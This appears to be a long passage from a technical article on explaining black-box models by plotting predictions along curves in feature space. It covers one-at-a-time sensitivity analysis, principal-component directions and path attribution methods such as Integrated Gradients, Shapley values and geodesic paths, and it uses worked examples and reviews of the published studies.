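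*Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues, 2023) uses "counterfactual path" to mean an ordered list of features rather than a curve. Its algorithm shuffles the values of one feature among all the cases, then those of the next, until enough predictions have changed. It then uses many such lists to rank the features by importance. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) produces something closer to a curve, because it starts from one real case and changes its features one after another, each at most once. For numeric features, the inspector could join these altered cases into a continuous path with straight lines parallel to the axes, but every corner might lie away from the data.

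### What a bent curve can hide

A latent curve may miss its anchor. Suppose the decoder returns an application for 6,000 marks over 48 months as 6,300 marks over 46 months. If the bank accepts scores of 0.5 or more, and the model gives the real application 0.48 and the decoded one 0.52, the plot starts on the wrong side of the threshold. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) states that its counterfactuals assume the encoder and decoder are inverses of each other. The usual check of the plot's height at t₀ exposes the error, and marking the real case's prediction as a separate dot shows it to readers. One could also add the difference x₀ − G(z₀) to every point on the curve. The curve would then pass through the anchor, but its other points would no longer be realistic by the decoder's standard. A normalizing flow has no such mismatch, though in the test by Pegios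 and colleagues the flow's curve was the one that ran through the hole.

The generative model also determines which features change together. If long loans in the training data mostly went to younger people, a latent direction that shortens the loan may also make the applicant older, and the change in the prediction then combines both effects. In a table of data, labels for all the features would reveal this, but in an image the side effect may be a change in lighting or background that nobody notices. Zaher and colleagues found that several earlier methods produced realistic-looking images that flipped the classifier's decision without showing the desired class.

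A graph route contains real cases only at its nodes, so the inspector has to interpolate along the links to get a continuous curve. When a minimum score is the only condition, the shortest route to the nearest qualifying case cannot pass through another qualifying case, so the score always crosses the threshold on the last link. The most interesting part of the plot therefore relies on interpolated inputs. On the route from 0 to 8, these inputs are pixel blends of two real images. Decoding a latent line between the two images would give more plausible intermediate steps but would add the decoder's own errors.

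Finally, a curve that avoids rare inputs cannot reveal how the model fails on them. A model that is right everywhere on the circle but returns nonsense at its centre makes no errors along any arc. The traffic-sign network's trouble with rotated stop signs would probably have stayed hidden too, because a generative model trained on the same upright signs is unlikely to produce a rotated one. When both ends of a bent curve are known, the inspector can also plot the model's predictions along the straight line between them. A dip that appears only on the straight line comes from inputs that the bent curve avoided, and the inspector can then check whether such inputs could reach the model in use.

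## Comparison with varying one feature at a time

Older plots that vary one feature at a time are a special case of plotting predictions along a straight line x₀ + t·v. In these plots, v is eᵢ, the vector with a 1 for feature i and a 0 for every other feature. Brenning likewise describes dependence plots in general as following one of the base vectors of feature space.

For some models, the d single-feature curves through the anchor already contain everything a slanting line could show. Suppose f is a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Then

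f(x₀ + t·v) − f(x₀) = Σᵢ [ fᵢ(x₀ᵢ + t·vᵢ) − fᵢ(x₀ᵢ) ]

Each bracket is the difference between two heights on one of the d single-feature curves. If the features do not interact, adding these differences gives the response along any other line, but the sum is generally wrong if they do.

### Two counterexamples

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with the anchor at (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the product at zero. Both single-feature curves are flat, so someone who saw only these two plots would conclude that neither feature matters. But if both features rise together, along (t/√2, t/√2), the response is t²/2.

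The single-feature curves for (x₁ − x₂)² are misleading in the opposite way. Both are steep from the same anchor, but the prediction stays at zero along the diagonal. All directions in the table have length 1, so t is the distance from the anchor.

| Line through (0, 0) | Response of x₁x₂ | Response of (x₁ − x₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| Only x₁ changes | 0 | t² |
| Only x₂ changes | 0 | t² |
| Both rise equally | t²/2 | 0 |
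| x₁ rises as x₂ falls | −t²/2 | 2t² |

Second derivatives explain both cases. If Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of f with respect to features i and j at the anchor, the response bends there at the rate

r″(0) = Σᵢ vᵢ²·Hᵢᵢ + 2·Σᵢ﹤ⱼ vᵢvⱼ·Hᵢⱼ

A single-feature curve depends only on its own Hᵢᵢ. The mixed terms Hᵢⱼ, which describe how pairs of features interact near the anchor, affect only lines along which at least two features change. With 20 features, there are 20 Hᵢᵢ terms and 190 mixed terms. For the product x₁x₂, the mixed term is the only nonzero one. For (x₁ − x₂)², it cancels the other two terms along the diagonal.

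ICE plots usually show the curves of many cases in one chart. For the product x₁x₂, a case with x₂ = b has the curve b·x₁, so the chart shows straight lines that cross at zero. Their differing slopes show the interaction, which isn't visible in the anchor's own two curves. However, partial dependence, the average of these lines, is also flat if x₂ averages zero.

The chart does not give the prediction for this applicant when both features change. If the model had only two features, a reader could find the prediction at (0.5, 0.5) on the curve of any case with x₂ = 0.5. With 20 features, that case would also have to match the applicant in the other 18. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) likewise lists the difficulty of displaying interactions among many features as a limitation of ICE plots.

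The second function matters most when the features are correlated. Suppose that every data point lies on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, as the two temperatures in the bike records nearly do. The model then predicts zero for every case in the data, and a model that always returned zero would fit equally well. The steep single-feature curves show predictions for inputs that were not in the training data. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that both ICE and partial dependence rely on independent inputs. The calculation itself doesn't need this assumption, since the model's output can be computed exactly for any input, but independence matters when someone reads the plot as a description of cases that occur.

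Accumulated local effects (ALE) pass this test. The slope of (x₁ − x₂)² with respect to x₁ is 2(x₁ − x₂), which is zero at every point on the diagonal, so with narrow intervals both ALE plots are nearly flat. For the simpler function x₁ − x₂ on the same data, however, one ALE plot rises with slope 1 and the other falls with slope 1, although the prediction is the same for every case. The plots appear to show two strong effects, and the reader has to notice that they cancel, whereas a plot of the response along the diagonal is flat.

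### The corners of the cube

Researchers who simulate physical or economic systems had this argument before machine learning researchers did. They use sensitivity analysis, which the position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis* defines as the study of how a system's inputs relate to and influence its outputs. The paper counts data-driven models among such systems.

In the most popular version, one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller sets every input to a nominal value, moves one input to its maximum and minimum, records the output, and resets that input before moving the next. This gives d single-feature curves through one point, with three samples on each. That point is usually a best guess and need not be a real case.

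Saltelli and Annoni offered a geometric proof against the practice in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) repeats the argument with a cube of side 1, whose centre is the nominal point. Moving one input by ½ in either direction reaches the middle of a face but never a corner. All the points the analysis can visit therefore lie inside the ball that just fits into the cube. For an even number of inputs d, the ball fills the share

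(π/4)^(d/2) / (d/2)!

of the cube's volume. That is 79% for two inputs, 31% for four, 8% for six and 0.25% for ten. With 20 inputs, as many as a German loan application has, the share is about 0.0000025%. Nearly all of the cube's volume is in the corners, where several inputs are far from their nominal values at once.

Even the ball's share of the volume overstates how much the method covers, because the analysis stays on a cross of d line segments inside the ball, and line segments have no volume. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls this share a "very generous upper bound". In a summary for general readers, Saltelli (2016) compares a modeller with ten inputs to someone totally blind to what the model does when its inputs can vary freely.

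That conclusion is too strong for trained models. In a simulation, the cube typically contains the values that the modeller considers possible, and every corner may be a state worth checking. The feature space of a trained model has corners that no case comes near, such as a hot afternoon that feels freezing. If the data lie close to a diagonal, most of the unexplored volume contains no data, and skipping it may matter little. Volume also doesn't measure how much the model's output varies. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* accepts one-at-a-time analysis for a model proven to be linear. The formula for sums above implies that this analysis also works for any additive model if the inspector samples each curve densely enough.

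A single slanting line does not solve the coverage problem either, because it has no volume, just like the cross. The main diagonal of a ten-dimensional cube reaches only two of the 1,024 corners. It is also shorter than the cross, with a length of √10, or about 3.2, compared with a total of 10 for the cross's ten segments. A curve that bent back and forth often enough could come close to every point, but nobody could make sense of the resulting plot. Saltelli recommends spreading the test points as evenly as possible over all combinations of inputs. A slanting line is useful when its direction matters, for example because an applicant's features could change in that direction or because a search found an unusual response there.

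### The same small change from many starting points

One-at-a-time changes become much more informative when the modeller repeats them from many starting points. Scholbeck and colleagues credit Morris's 1991 method for screening important inputs with introducing the elementary effect,

EEᵢ(x) = [ f(x + Δ·eᵢ) − f(x) ] / Δ

where the size of the step Δ can vary. It is the average slope over a short piece of a single-feature curve. With d features, a starting point needs one query for itself and one for each changed feature, so 100 starting points and 20 features take 2,100 queries.

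For f = x₁x₂, the elementary effect of x₁ at a point (a, b) is b. It is zero at the anchor (0, 0), positive at some other starting points and negative at the rest. If the positive and negative values balance, their mean is zero but their spread is large, which shows that x₁ matters. For (x₁ − x₂)², the effect of x₁ is 2(a − b) + Δ. At data points on the diagonal, this equals Δ, so it approaches zero as the step gets smaller. Starting from many data points and taking small steps therefore avoids both mistakes while still changing only one feature at a time.

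Summarizing a feature's derivatives by their mean and spread can also hide the difference between a curved effect and an interaction. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2023) examines the derivatives of a neural network with respect to each feature at every data point. It starts from a scheme in which a feature has a linear relationship with the output if the derivatives have a non-zero mean and almost no spread, and a non-linear one if the spread is large. For the product x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which has a large spread, so the scheme classes the relationship as non-linear even though every single-feature curve is a straight line. A plot of a few curves would distinguish this interaction from a curved effect.

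Pizarroso and colleagues are more concerned about features that matter only for a few cases. In place of a single average, they plot

M_α = ( (1/N) · Σₖ |∂f/∂xⱼ (xₖ)|^α )^(1/α)

for all values of α from 1 upwards, where k runs over the N data points. At α = 1 this is the mean size of the derivative, and as α grows it approaches the largest value. Suppose one feature has a derivative of 10 at one case in 100 and 0 at the others, while another has a derivative of 0.5 everywhere. At α = 1 the values are 0.1 and 0.5, so the widespread effect looks more important. At α = 2 they are 1 and 0.5, and in the limit 10 and 0.5. A feature whose value climbs steeply with α has a strong effect on a few cases, and those cases make good anchors for a closer look. But M_α doesn't indicate which other features those cases have in common, or what would happen if several features changed together.

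### Directions taken from the data

Brenning studies a model with too many features for one-feature plots to be useful. A random forest classifies 1,000 locations in the Andes of central Chile, half of them on rock glaciers, which are masses of creeping, ice-rich frozen ground with no ice visible on the surface. Six of the 46 features describe the terrain, such as the slope. The other 40 come from filters that detect stripes in satellite images, because rock glaciers have ridges and furrows. The filters differ only in settings such as their width, so these 40 features nearly duplicate one another. A filter feature's strongest correlation with another feature has a median of 0.92, compared with 0.60 for the terrain features.

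The 46 ALE plots for this model have no describable pattern. Features that are near copies of each other cause this problem even in very simple models. If a model averages 40 features that always rise and fall together, each single-feature curve has a slope of 1/40, while the prediction has a slope of 1 along the line where all 40 rise together. Each single-feature plot is accurate, but it makes its feature look unimportant.

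Brenning therefore replaces the original axes with principal components. Once all features are scaled to the same spread, the first component is the direction in which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones, and there are as many components as features. For two features with correlation ρ, the first component is (1, 1)/√2 and accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the total variance. With ρ = 0.92 that is 96%, which leaves 4% for the component along which one feature rises and the other falls.

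To plot predictions along a component, let T be the function that turns an input's feature values into component values, and define a new model

g(w) = f( T⁻¹(w) )

The inspector changes one coordinate of w, converts the result back into 46 feature values and runs f on them without retraining it. Principal components are a linear change of coordinates, so this moves all the features along a straight line. Brenning applies ALE, partial dependence and other existing methods to g as if it were any other model. An ALE plot of g combines short steps taken from many cases, so it has no anchor. The direction v can still be used with any anchor, because x₀ + t·v is defined for every x₀.

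Three ALE plots along principal components cover 71.6% of the variance of all 46 features. These components mix terrain with texture, so Brenning also computes components for the 40 texture features alone and leaves the terrain features as they are. The first texture component is roughly the average of all 40 features and measures how striped the surface is. The predicted probability of a rock glacier rises with it. The second contrasts groups of filters. Its high values indicate an incoherent pattern and mostly go with a prediction of no rock glacier, perhaps because of landforms such as erosion gullies. In a test that shuffles the values of one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, the first two texture components ranked very highly. The separate texture features seemed unimportant, as one would expect when dozens of near copies remain in place.

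Reducing 46 plots to three helps, but the 71.6% describes the data, not the predictions. Principal components are computed from how the features vary, without using f. In the example (x₁ − x₂)² with highly correlated features, the first component runs along the diagonal, where the prediction is constant. The prediction changes only along the second component, so keeping only the first would miss the entire effect. A search for the highest utility can find this effect because it uses f, but it doesn't favor directions in which the data actually vary.

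Brenning offers two alternatives for people who find components hard to interpret. Partial orthogonalisation keeps one chosen feature xₛ and lets the others follow it as far as they are correlated with it. With all features standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it defines

wₛ = xₛ, wᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢ·xₛ

where bᵢ is the correlation between the two features. If wₛ changes and every wᵢ stays fixed, then xᵢ moves by bᵢ for each unit of xₛ. For example, take a correlation of 0.9 between the two temperatures and a hot hour at (1.5, 1.5). Lowering the feeling temperature to 0 also lowers the air temperature by 1.35, to 0.15. A single-feature curve would leave it at 1.5, which is outside the ellipse that marked the limit of the data in the earlier example. The plot's axis can still carry the name of one feature, but its slope now includes the effects of all the features that moved along with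 it.

The other alternative is to define a direction by hand, such as the average of a group of features, the difference between daytime and night-time temperatures, or a line between two cluster centres. The 2023 journal version of the study corrects the formula for this line to t·c₁ + (1 − t)·c₂, so that the line reaches both centres.

The journal version also compares a hand-made direction with retraining the model on an added feature. The example is the topographic wetness index, a standard measure of how much water collects at a place, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of catchment area to the tangent of the slope. The 46 features include catchment area and slope but not the index. One can plot predictions against the index by changing area and slope along with it, or retrain the forest with the index as a 47th feature and vary only that feature. The plots looked similar, but changing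 the index while area and slope stay fixed produces inputs that contradict its formula. In the partial dependence plot of the retrained model, 35% of the inputs deviated from the formula by more than 5%, compared with 6% when area and slope followed the index. For ALE, which takes only small steps, the figures were 3.5% and 1%.

### Uncorrelated components and empty regions

Brenning claims that converting back from component values avoids extrapolation if all the values correspond to points in the region the data support. This is true, but a plot rarely meets the condition. A partial dependence plot sets one component to the same value for every case and leaves the other components unchanged, so the resulting combinations may not resemble any real case.

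Principal components are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The coordinates of the previous section's twelve data points on the unit circle have zero correlation and equal variance, so the original axes already serve as principal components, and the transformation changes nothing. Computing partial dependence at w₁ = 0 means setting the first coordinate of all twelve points to zero. The two points at the top and bottom stay on the circle, but the other ten move inside it, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) land in the empty centre.

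The exception is data with a multivariate normal distribution, for which uncorrelated components are independent, as Brenning notes. Brenning is also more careful about the general case in the journal version, writing that a transformation can make extrapolation better or worse and that data with several peaks need particular care. In the paper's wetness-index test, the partial dependence plot used slope angles up to about 20 degrees outside the observed range, which doubled the range, while ALE widened it by only about a quarter. So most of the protection against extrapolation comes from taking small steps away from real cases, which works in any coordinates. The inspector still has to check where the data end along a line through an anchor.

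### Fixed changes in several features

Instead of a plot, the inspector may want a single number for a particular joint change, such as a loan that is 12 months shorter and 1,000 marks smaller. Scholbeck and colleagues call this number a forward marginal effect:

fME(h) = f(x + h) − f(x)

where h lists the change in each feature and may contain any number of non-zero entries. When only one entry is non-zero, it is the vertical distance between two points on an ICE curve. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest choosing steps that have a practical meaning, or one standard deviation of the feature, and reducing them if x + h leaves the data.

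The effect of changing two features together, minus the sum of their separate effects, measures how much they interact over a given step. Computing it takes four queries and no plot. For x₁x₂, raising both features from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by 1, while raising either alone doesn't change it, so the whole effect comes from the combination. For (x₁ − x₂)², each separate change adds 1 but the joint change adds 0, so the interaction is −2.

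Scholbeck and colleagues pair each forward marginal effect with the non-linearity measure described earlier, which equals 1 for a perfectly straight response. For x₁x₂ along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the response is t², the straight line is t, and the measure is

1 − (1/30) / (4/45) = 0.625

If half the change in the features gave half the effect, the model would return 0.5 at the midpoint, but it returns 0.25. Along the same diagonal, the score for (x₁ − x₂)² is undefined because the response is a flat line and the formula divides zero by zero. Any program that reports the measure needs a separate rule for flat responses.

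For a given patient, Scholbeck and colleagues also suggest searching for the largest changes in age and weight that keep the measure at 0.9 or above. Shrinking both changes by the same factor then shrinks their effect on the predicted risk by roughly that factor.

Marginal effects are easy to average over many cases, but positive and negative effects can cancel, as they do for x₁x₂. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore use a decision tree to group cases with similar effects. In their model of Boston house prices, one more room per home raises the predicted price by $5,430 on average, with a standard deviation of 68% of that average. One of the four groups contains 113 districts with at most about 6.4 rooms per home and few residents of low social status. In this group, the average effect is $6,790, with a standard deviation of 31% of that average, and the average non-linearity score is 0.93,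 so a single number describes the effect of an extra room quite well.

### What people can read from the plots

A bank employee can say that the score falls with loan duration, but has no equally simple way to describe how it changes along the direction "0.87 parts amount and 0.5 parts duration". If the score rises by 0.2 along that direction, the plot doesn't show how much of the rise is due to each feature. Brenning's texture components had understandable meanings, but it took experts to identify them, and the components that mixed terrain with texture were less clear.

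Inouye and colleagues did not test whether people read their plots correctly. A later study of readers comes closest, although it compares other kinds of plot. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a model that draws one or more curves for each feature, each with a condition for when it applies. For the bike data, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The curves show this interaction without varying two features together. The more common way to show it is a main curve plus heatmaps, which use colour for the joint effect of two features.

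In an online study, 25 people whose experience with machine learning ranged from none to expert answered two questions about the effect of the hour. They got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. When asked how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, 40% answered correctly with the curves and 12% with the heatmaps. On the other question, 68% answered correctly with the curves and 56% with the heatmaps. The 13 participants who considered themselves advanced or expert got 65% right with the curves and 31% with the heatmaps.

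The comparison was not balanced, as the study itself reports. All participants saw the curves first, after standardised instructions and a warm-up on an artificial model, whereas the heatmaps appeared only with the more complicated bike data. With 25 people and two questions per format, the exact size of the gap is also uncertain. Still, people plausibly find it easier to read heights from a line than to add up colours from several heatmaps, and a plot along a slanting line shares that advantage. The study did not include such a plot, so it does not show how well people cope with an axis on which three features change. Nearly half of the answers were wrong even with the simpler curves, which suggests caution.

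Conditional curves become harder to read as conditions are added, because each further level of conditions can double the number of curves. Three levels produce up to eight curves for one feature. On the bike data, the typical prediction error fell from 74 rentals with one level to 62 with two and 57 with three, but according to the study, eight curves no longer answer its questions at a glance. An inspector needs only one curve to see how the prediction for one case changes when several features change together in a particular way.

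### Changes in the data and changes in the world

Neither kind of plot shows on its own what would happen if someone changed the features in reality. According to *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), some researchers hold that partial dependence and ICE plots can yield causal information, but only with extra assumptions. These assumptions concern the process that produced the data, and the model's predictions cannot confirm them.

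Changing features together according to their correlations makes the inputs look more realistic, but it does not supply these assumptions. In the bike example, partial orthogonalisation lowers the air temperature by 0.9 standard deviations for each standard deviation that the feeling temperature falls. If a cold front arrives, both temperatures do fall. But if the feeling temperature falls because the wind picks up, the air temperature may not change, and the ordinary single-feature curve, with the wind adjusted as well, would be closer to what happens. The right direction depends on why the feeling temperature changed, and the correlation between the two temperatures is the same in either case.

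## Dividing a change in prediction among features along a curve

A bank that has to give an applicant reasons for a rejection may need to know how much each feature contributed to a change in the score. It can calculate this by following the curve in small steps and crediting each feature with its part of every small change, though the result depends on which curve it follows.

### One integral per feature

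Let the curve φ start at a baseline b, which is the input chosen for comparison, and end at the anchor x₀. By the chain rule, the slope of the response is a sum with one term per feature. Integrating each term separately gives that feature's share of the change, which many authors call its attribution:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(φ(t)) · φᵢ′(t) dt

The shares add up to the total because the terms add up to the slope, and the integral of a slope is the difference between the values at the two ends:

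A₁ + … + A_d = ∫₀¹ r′(t) dt = r(1) − r(0) = f(x₀) − f(b)

In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂ rises from 3 at (1, 2) to 5 at (2, 1). The first feature's share is 3 and the second's is −1. Moving along the curve at a different speed changes the slopes but not the shares.

The formula fails for decision trees because their slope is zero except at jumps, so every feature's share would be zero. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) describes an extension that credits each jump to the feature whose threshold the curve crosses there.

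### The straight line from a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the best-known version of this calculation, Integrated Gradients. Economists already had a similar formula for dividing the cost of a project among its participants. Integrated Gradients uses a straight line, so each feature changes at a constant rate:

Aᵢ = (x₀ᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( b + t·(x₀ − b) ) dt

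A feature's share is its total change multiplied by the model's average sensitivity to it along the line. The sensitivity at the anchor alone is not enough, because the model's output can level off before the line reaches the anchor. For example, the one-feature model 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. If the anchor is at x = 2, the slope there is zero, which would give the feature no credit. The average slope from 0 to 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct share, 1.

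In practice, a program adds up the derivatives at 20 to 300 points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues found accurate to within about 5%. If the shares do not add up to the actual difference in the prediction, the program needs more points. The researchers also used the shares to find a design flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given target. Because of the flaw, several atoms had identical shares although they were bonded to different atoms.

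### The same total with different shares

For f = x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the prediction from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other, so A₁ adds up x₂ while x₁ changes, and A₂ adds up x₁ while x₂ changes. On the curve (s, s²), this gives

A₁ = ∫₀¹ s² ds = 1/3 and A₂ = ∫₀¹ s · 2s ds = 2/3

| Curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
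|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (s, s) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bent curve (s, s²) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If x₁ changes first, the product stays at zero until x₂ starts to change, so x₂ gets all the credit. The path between the curve's two ends affects each feature's share of the total change, but not the total itself, which depends only on the ends.

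With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, A₁ is the area under the curve. The straight line and the bent curve enclose an area of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Ward and colleagues show that for products of two features, the shift in shares is proportional to the area between the curves. They also show that the curve makes no difference if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, so choosing a curve means choosing how to divide the credit for interactions.

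Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry. The model x₁x₂ treats its features alike and both rise from 0 to 1, so equal shares seem fair, but the bent curve gives unequal ones. They claim that Integrated Gradients is the only method using a single curve that gives equal shares in every such case. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. Another curve raises all features at the same rate and stops each when it reaches its final value. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), this curve has a corner at (1, 1). Features with equal starting and final values still move together along it, so they get equal shares if the model treats them alike.

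Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of conditions that single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, object that such results fix the class of methods in advance, so Integrated Gradients still depends on assumptions.

### Shapley values as an average over routes

One can also average over several curves instead of choosing one. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Ward and colleagues show that, for a model with a single baseline, a feature's Shapley value is its average share over all routes that change one feature at a time, in every possible order. Its share on each route is the change in the prediction as the feature moves from its baseline value to its final value. The calculation needs only the predictions at the corners of the routes, so it works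 with black-box access. For x₁x₂, one order gives the features shares of 0 and 1, and the other gives 1 and 0, so each feature's average is 1/2.

The straight line gave the same shares, and Ward and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for any sum of one-feature functions and products of two features. They can differ for other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an anchor at (1, 3). On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so it gets the whole change of 1, whereas the Shapley value of each feature is 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

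The methods also respond differently to a nonlinear change in a feature's scale. Suppose the model receives u = √x₂ instead of x₂ and computes x₁u², which gives the same prediction for every case. A straight line in the new coordinates is the curve (s, s²) in the old ones, so Integrated Gradients now gives 1/3 and 2/3. The Shapley values remain 1/2 each, because the routes have the same corners. Storing an applicant's income as a logarithm can therefore change the shares from Integrated Gradients, but converting it from marks to thousands of marks has no effect on them.

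Twenty features can be changed one at a time in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The paths for these orders share corners, so about a million predictions are enough to cover them all, but that number doubles with each added feature. Programs usually average over a random sample of orders instead.

Many corners combine some of the baseline's values with some of the anchor's and may be far from the data. To test the effect of this, Ward and colleagues used 600 artificial points in two clusters around (0, 0) and (1, 1), with strongly correlated features. They trained an ensemble of trees and explained its predictions for 20 points on the diagonal, using the 600 points as baselines. At first, the Shapley values and the straight-line shares both gave the two features nearly equal credit. They then retrained the model with up to 200 extra points spread evenly over the feature space. With all 200, the Shapley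 values made the first feature up to six times as important as the second, while the straight-line shares changed little.

The Shapley values changed because the extra points changed the model's predictions away from the diagonal, making them more accurate. Ward and colleagues see the change as a sign that Shapley values are sensitive to regions where the model is uncertain, but the new values are correct for the new model. Whether predictions away from the diagonal should count when the bank explains a case on it depends on what the bank wants to know.

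### Rules for choosing the curve

In images, Integrated Gradients often gives credit to scattered pixels outside the object. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces part of this noise to regions on the straight line where the prediction changes steeply. At each step, its method takes the pixels that have not reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives. The pixels' shares still add up to the total change in prediction, as they do along any curve.

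The route can depend on tiny differences in the baseline. Suppose the model is x₁x₂ and one feature moves at a time. From a baseline of (0.01, 0), x₁ moves first, so x₁ gets a share of 0 and x₂ gets 1. From (0, 0.01), x₂ moves first and the shares are swapped. The straight-line shares stay within 0.005 of 1/2 in both cases.

Kapishnikov and colleagues scored each method by how well its shares pick out the regions that people marked in an image, where 0.5 is chance. For one network on ImageNet photographs, the guided curve scored 0.712 and the straight line 0.655. On 165 retinal images used to detect eye disease in diabetics, the guided curve scored 0.619 and the straight line 0.833. Forcing the guided curve back to the straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863.

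An edge detector that does not use the network scored 0.610 on the same photographs. On a second collection, Open Images, it scored 0.606, compared with 0.557 for Integrated Gradients. The score therefore measures whether the credit falls where people expect it, and a method can score well without describing the network. Another measure, which reveals the highlighted regions and records how soon the network becomes confident, reversed the ranking on Open Images, with 0.634 for the guided curve and 0.694 for the straight line.

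Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, prefer the curve whose shares have the greatest variance, which concentrates the credit on a few features. For x₁x₂, the shares are then either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, which have the same variance. The resulting image may be easier to read, but the contrast between the features comes from the rule, since x₁x₂ is symmetric in the two features.

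The curve can also follow the data. If the data for the function x₁x₂ lay along x₂ = x₁², for example, the curve would be (s, s²) and the shares would be 1/3 and 2/3. Manifold Integrated Gradients, a method from 2024, uses geodesics computed from a generative model's decoder. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) say that the method produces realistic intermediate images but requires retraining the classifier on images the generative model has reconstructed, so the shares describe the retrained classifier, not the original.

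### Geodesics from the model's own gradients

Salek and Enguehard instead derive the curve from the model they want to explain. Their geodesics minimise a length that counts every rise and fall of the prediction:

L = ∫₀¹ |r′(t)| dt

They want to prevent large positive and negative shares from cancelling out, so they require that

|A₁| + … + |A_d| = |f(x₀) − f(b)|

and state as a theorem that a curve satisfies this condition exactly when it is a geodesic.

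The linear model f = 2x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample to the theorem. Every curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the shares 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the prediction changes by only 1, so no geodesic meets the condition. The condition is also a doubtful requirement, because a higher income and a longer loan may move a score in opposite directions, and a negative share is then correct.

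For x₁x₂, length does not determine a unique curve. The prediction never falls along any of the four curves in the table above, so they all have length 1 and satisfy the condition, even though they give the features different shares. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique where the model is flat, but here they are not unique even where it is not flat.

Their programs minimize a different quantity, which does distinguish between these curves. For models with few features, they link nearby sample points in a graph and weight the length of each link by the average size of the gradient along it. Links through steep regions therefore have a greater weighted length, even if the prediction doesn't change along them. For x₁x₂, the size of the gradient is the distance from the origin, and the curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with the smallest weighted length is the straight line.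 For images, they start with the straight line and shift its points away from steep regions, with a penalty for moving too far.

The first test used 10,000 artificial points in two interlocking half-moons, at several levels of noise. Salek and Enguehard ranked the test points by the sum of their absolute shares and measured "purity", the proportion of the top half that the model puts in the upper moon. They then added up purity over the noise levels, which gives 0.60 for a perfect result and about 0.30 for a random one.

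The second test used 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection and a black image as the baseline. They masked between 1% and 65% of the pixels, starting with those that had the largest absolute shares. They measured the drop in the predicted class's probability and how far its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) fell below zero. Higher numbers are better in all three columns of scores.

| Method | Half-moons, purity | Photographs, drop in probability | Photographs, log-odds | Seconds per photograph |
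|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic, graph | 0.531 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Geodesic, shifted line | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.361 | 0.20 | 1.18 | about 5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.328 | 0.21 | 1.28 | under 1 |
| Masking one region at a time | 0.520 | 0.19 | 1.16 | about 30 |
| Random | 0.299 | 0.16 | 0.86 | not given |

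Purity does not show whether a method divides the credit correctly. A method that gave the whole change in the prediction to the horizontal feature would score almost perfectly, because ranking points by the total change nearly sorts them by class. Purity also favours methods whose shares do not cancel, and Salek and Enguehard designed their method to have this property.

The photographs are better evidence, because masking the pixels that the geodesic method ranked highest reduced the network's confidence more. But Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that masking may also lower a score because the network has never seen such unnatural images. Both measures on the photographs use the same masks, so their agreement adds little. The measures test only the order of the absolute shares, and cannot show whether a share has the right size or sign.

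Salek and Enguehard report leads of 29% and 15% over the next-best method, though 1.44 is only 12.5% more than 1.28. They give no confidence intervals but argue that the gaps are large enough to be meaningful with 100 images. Readers cannot check that claim without knowing how much the results vary from image to image. The test also covers only one network.

### The input at the other end

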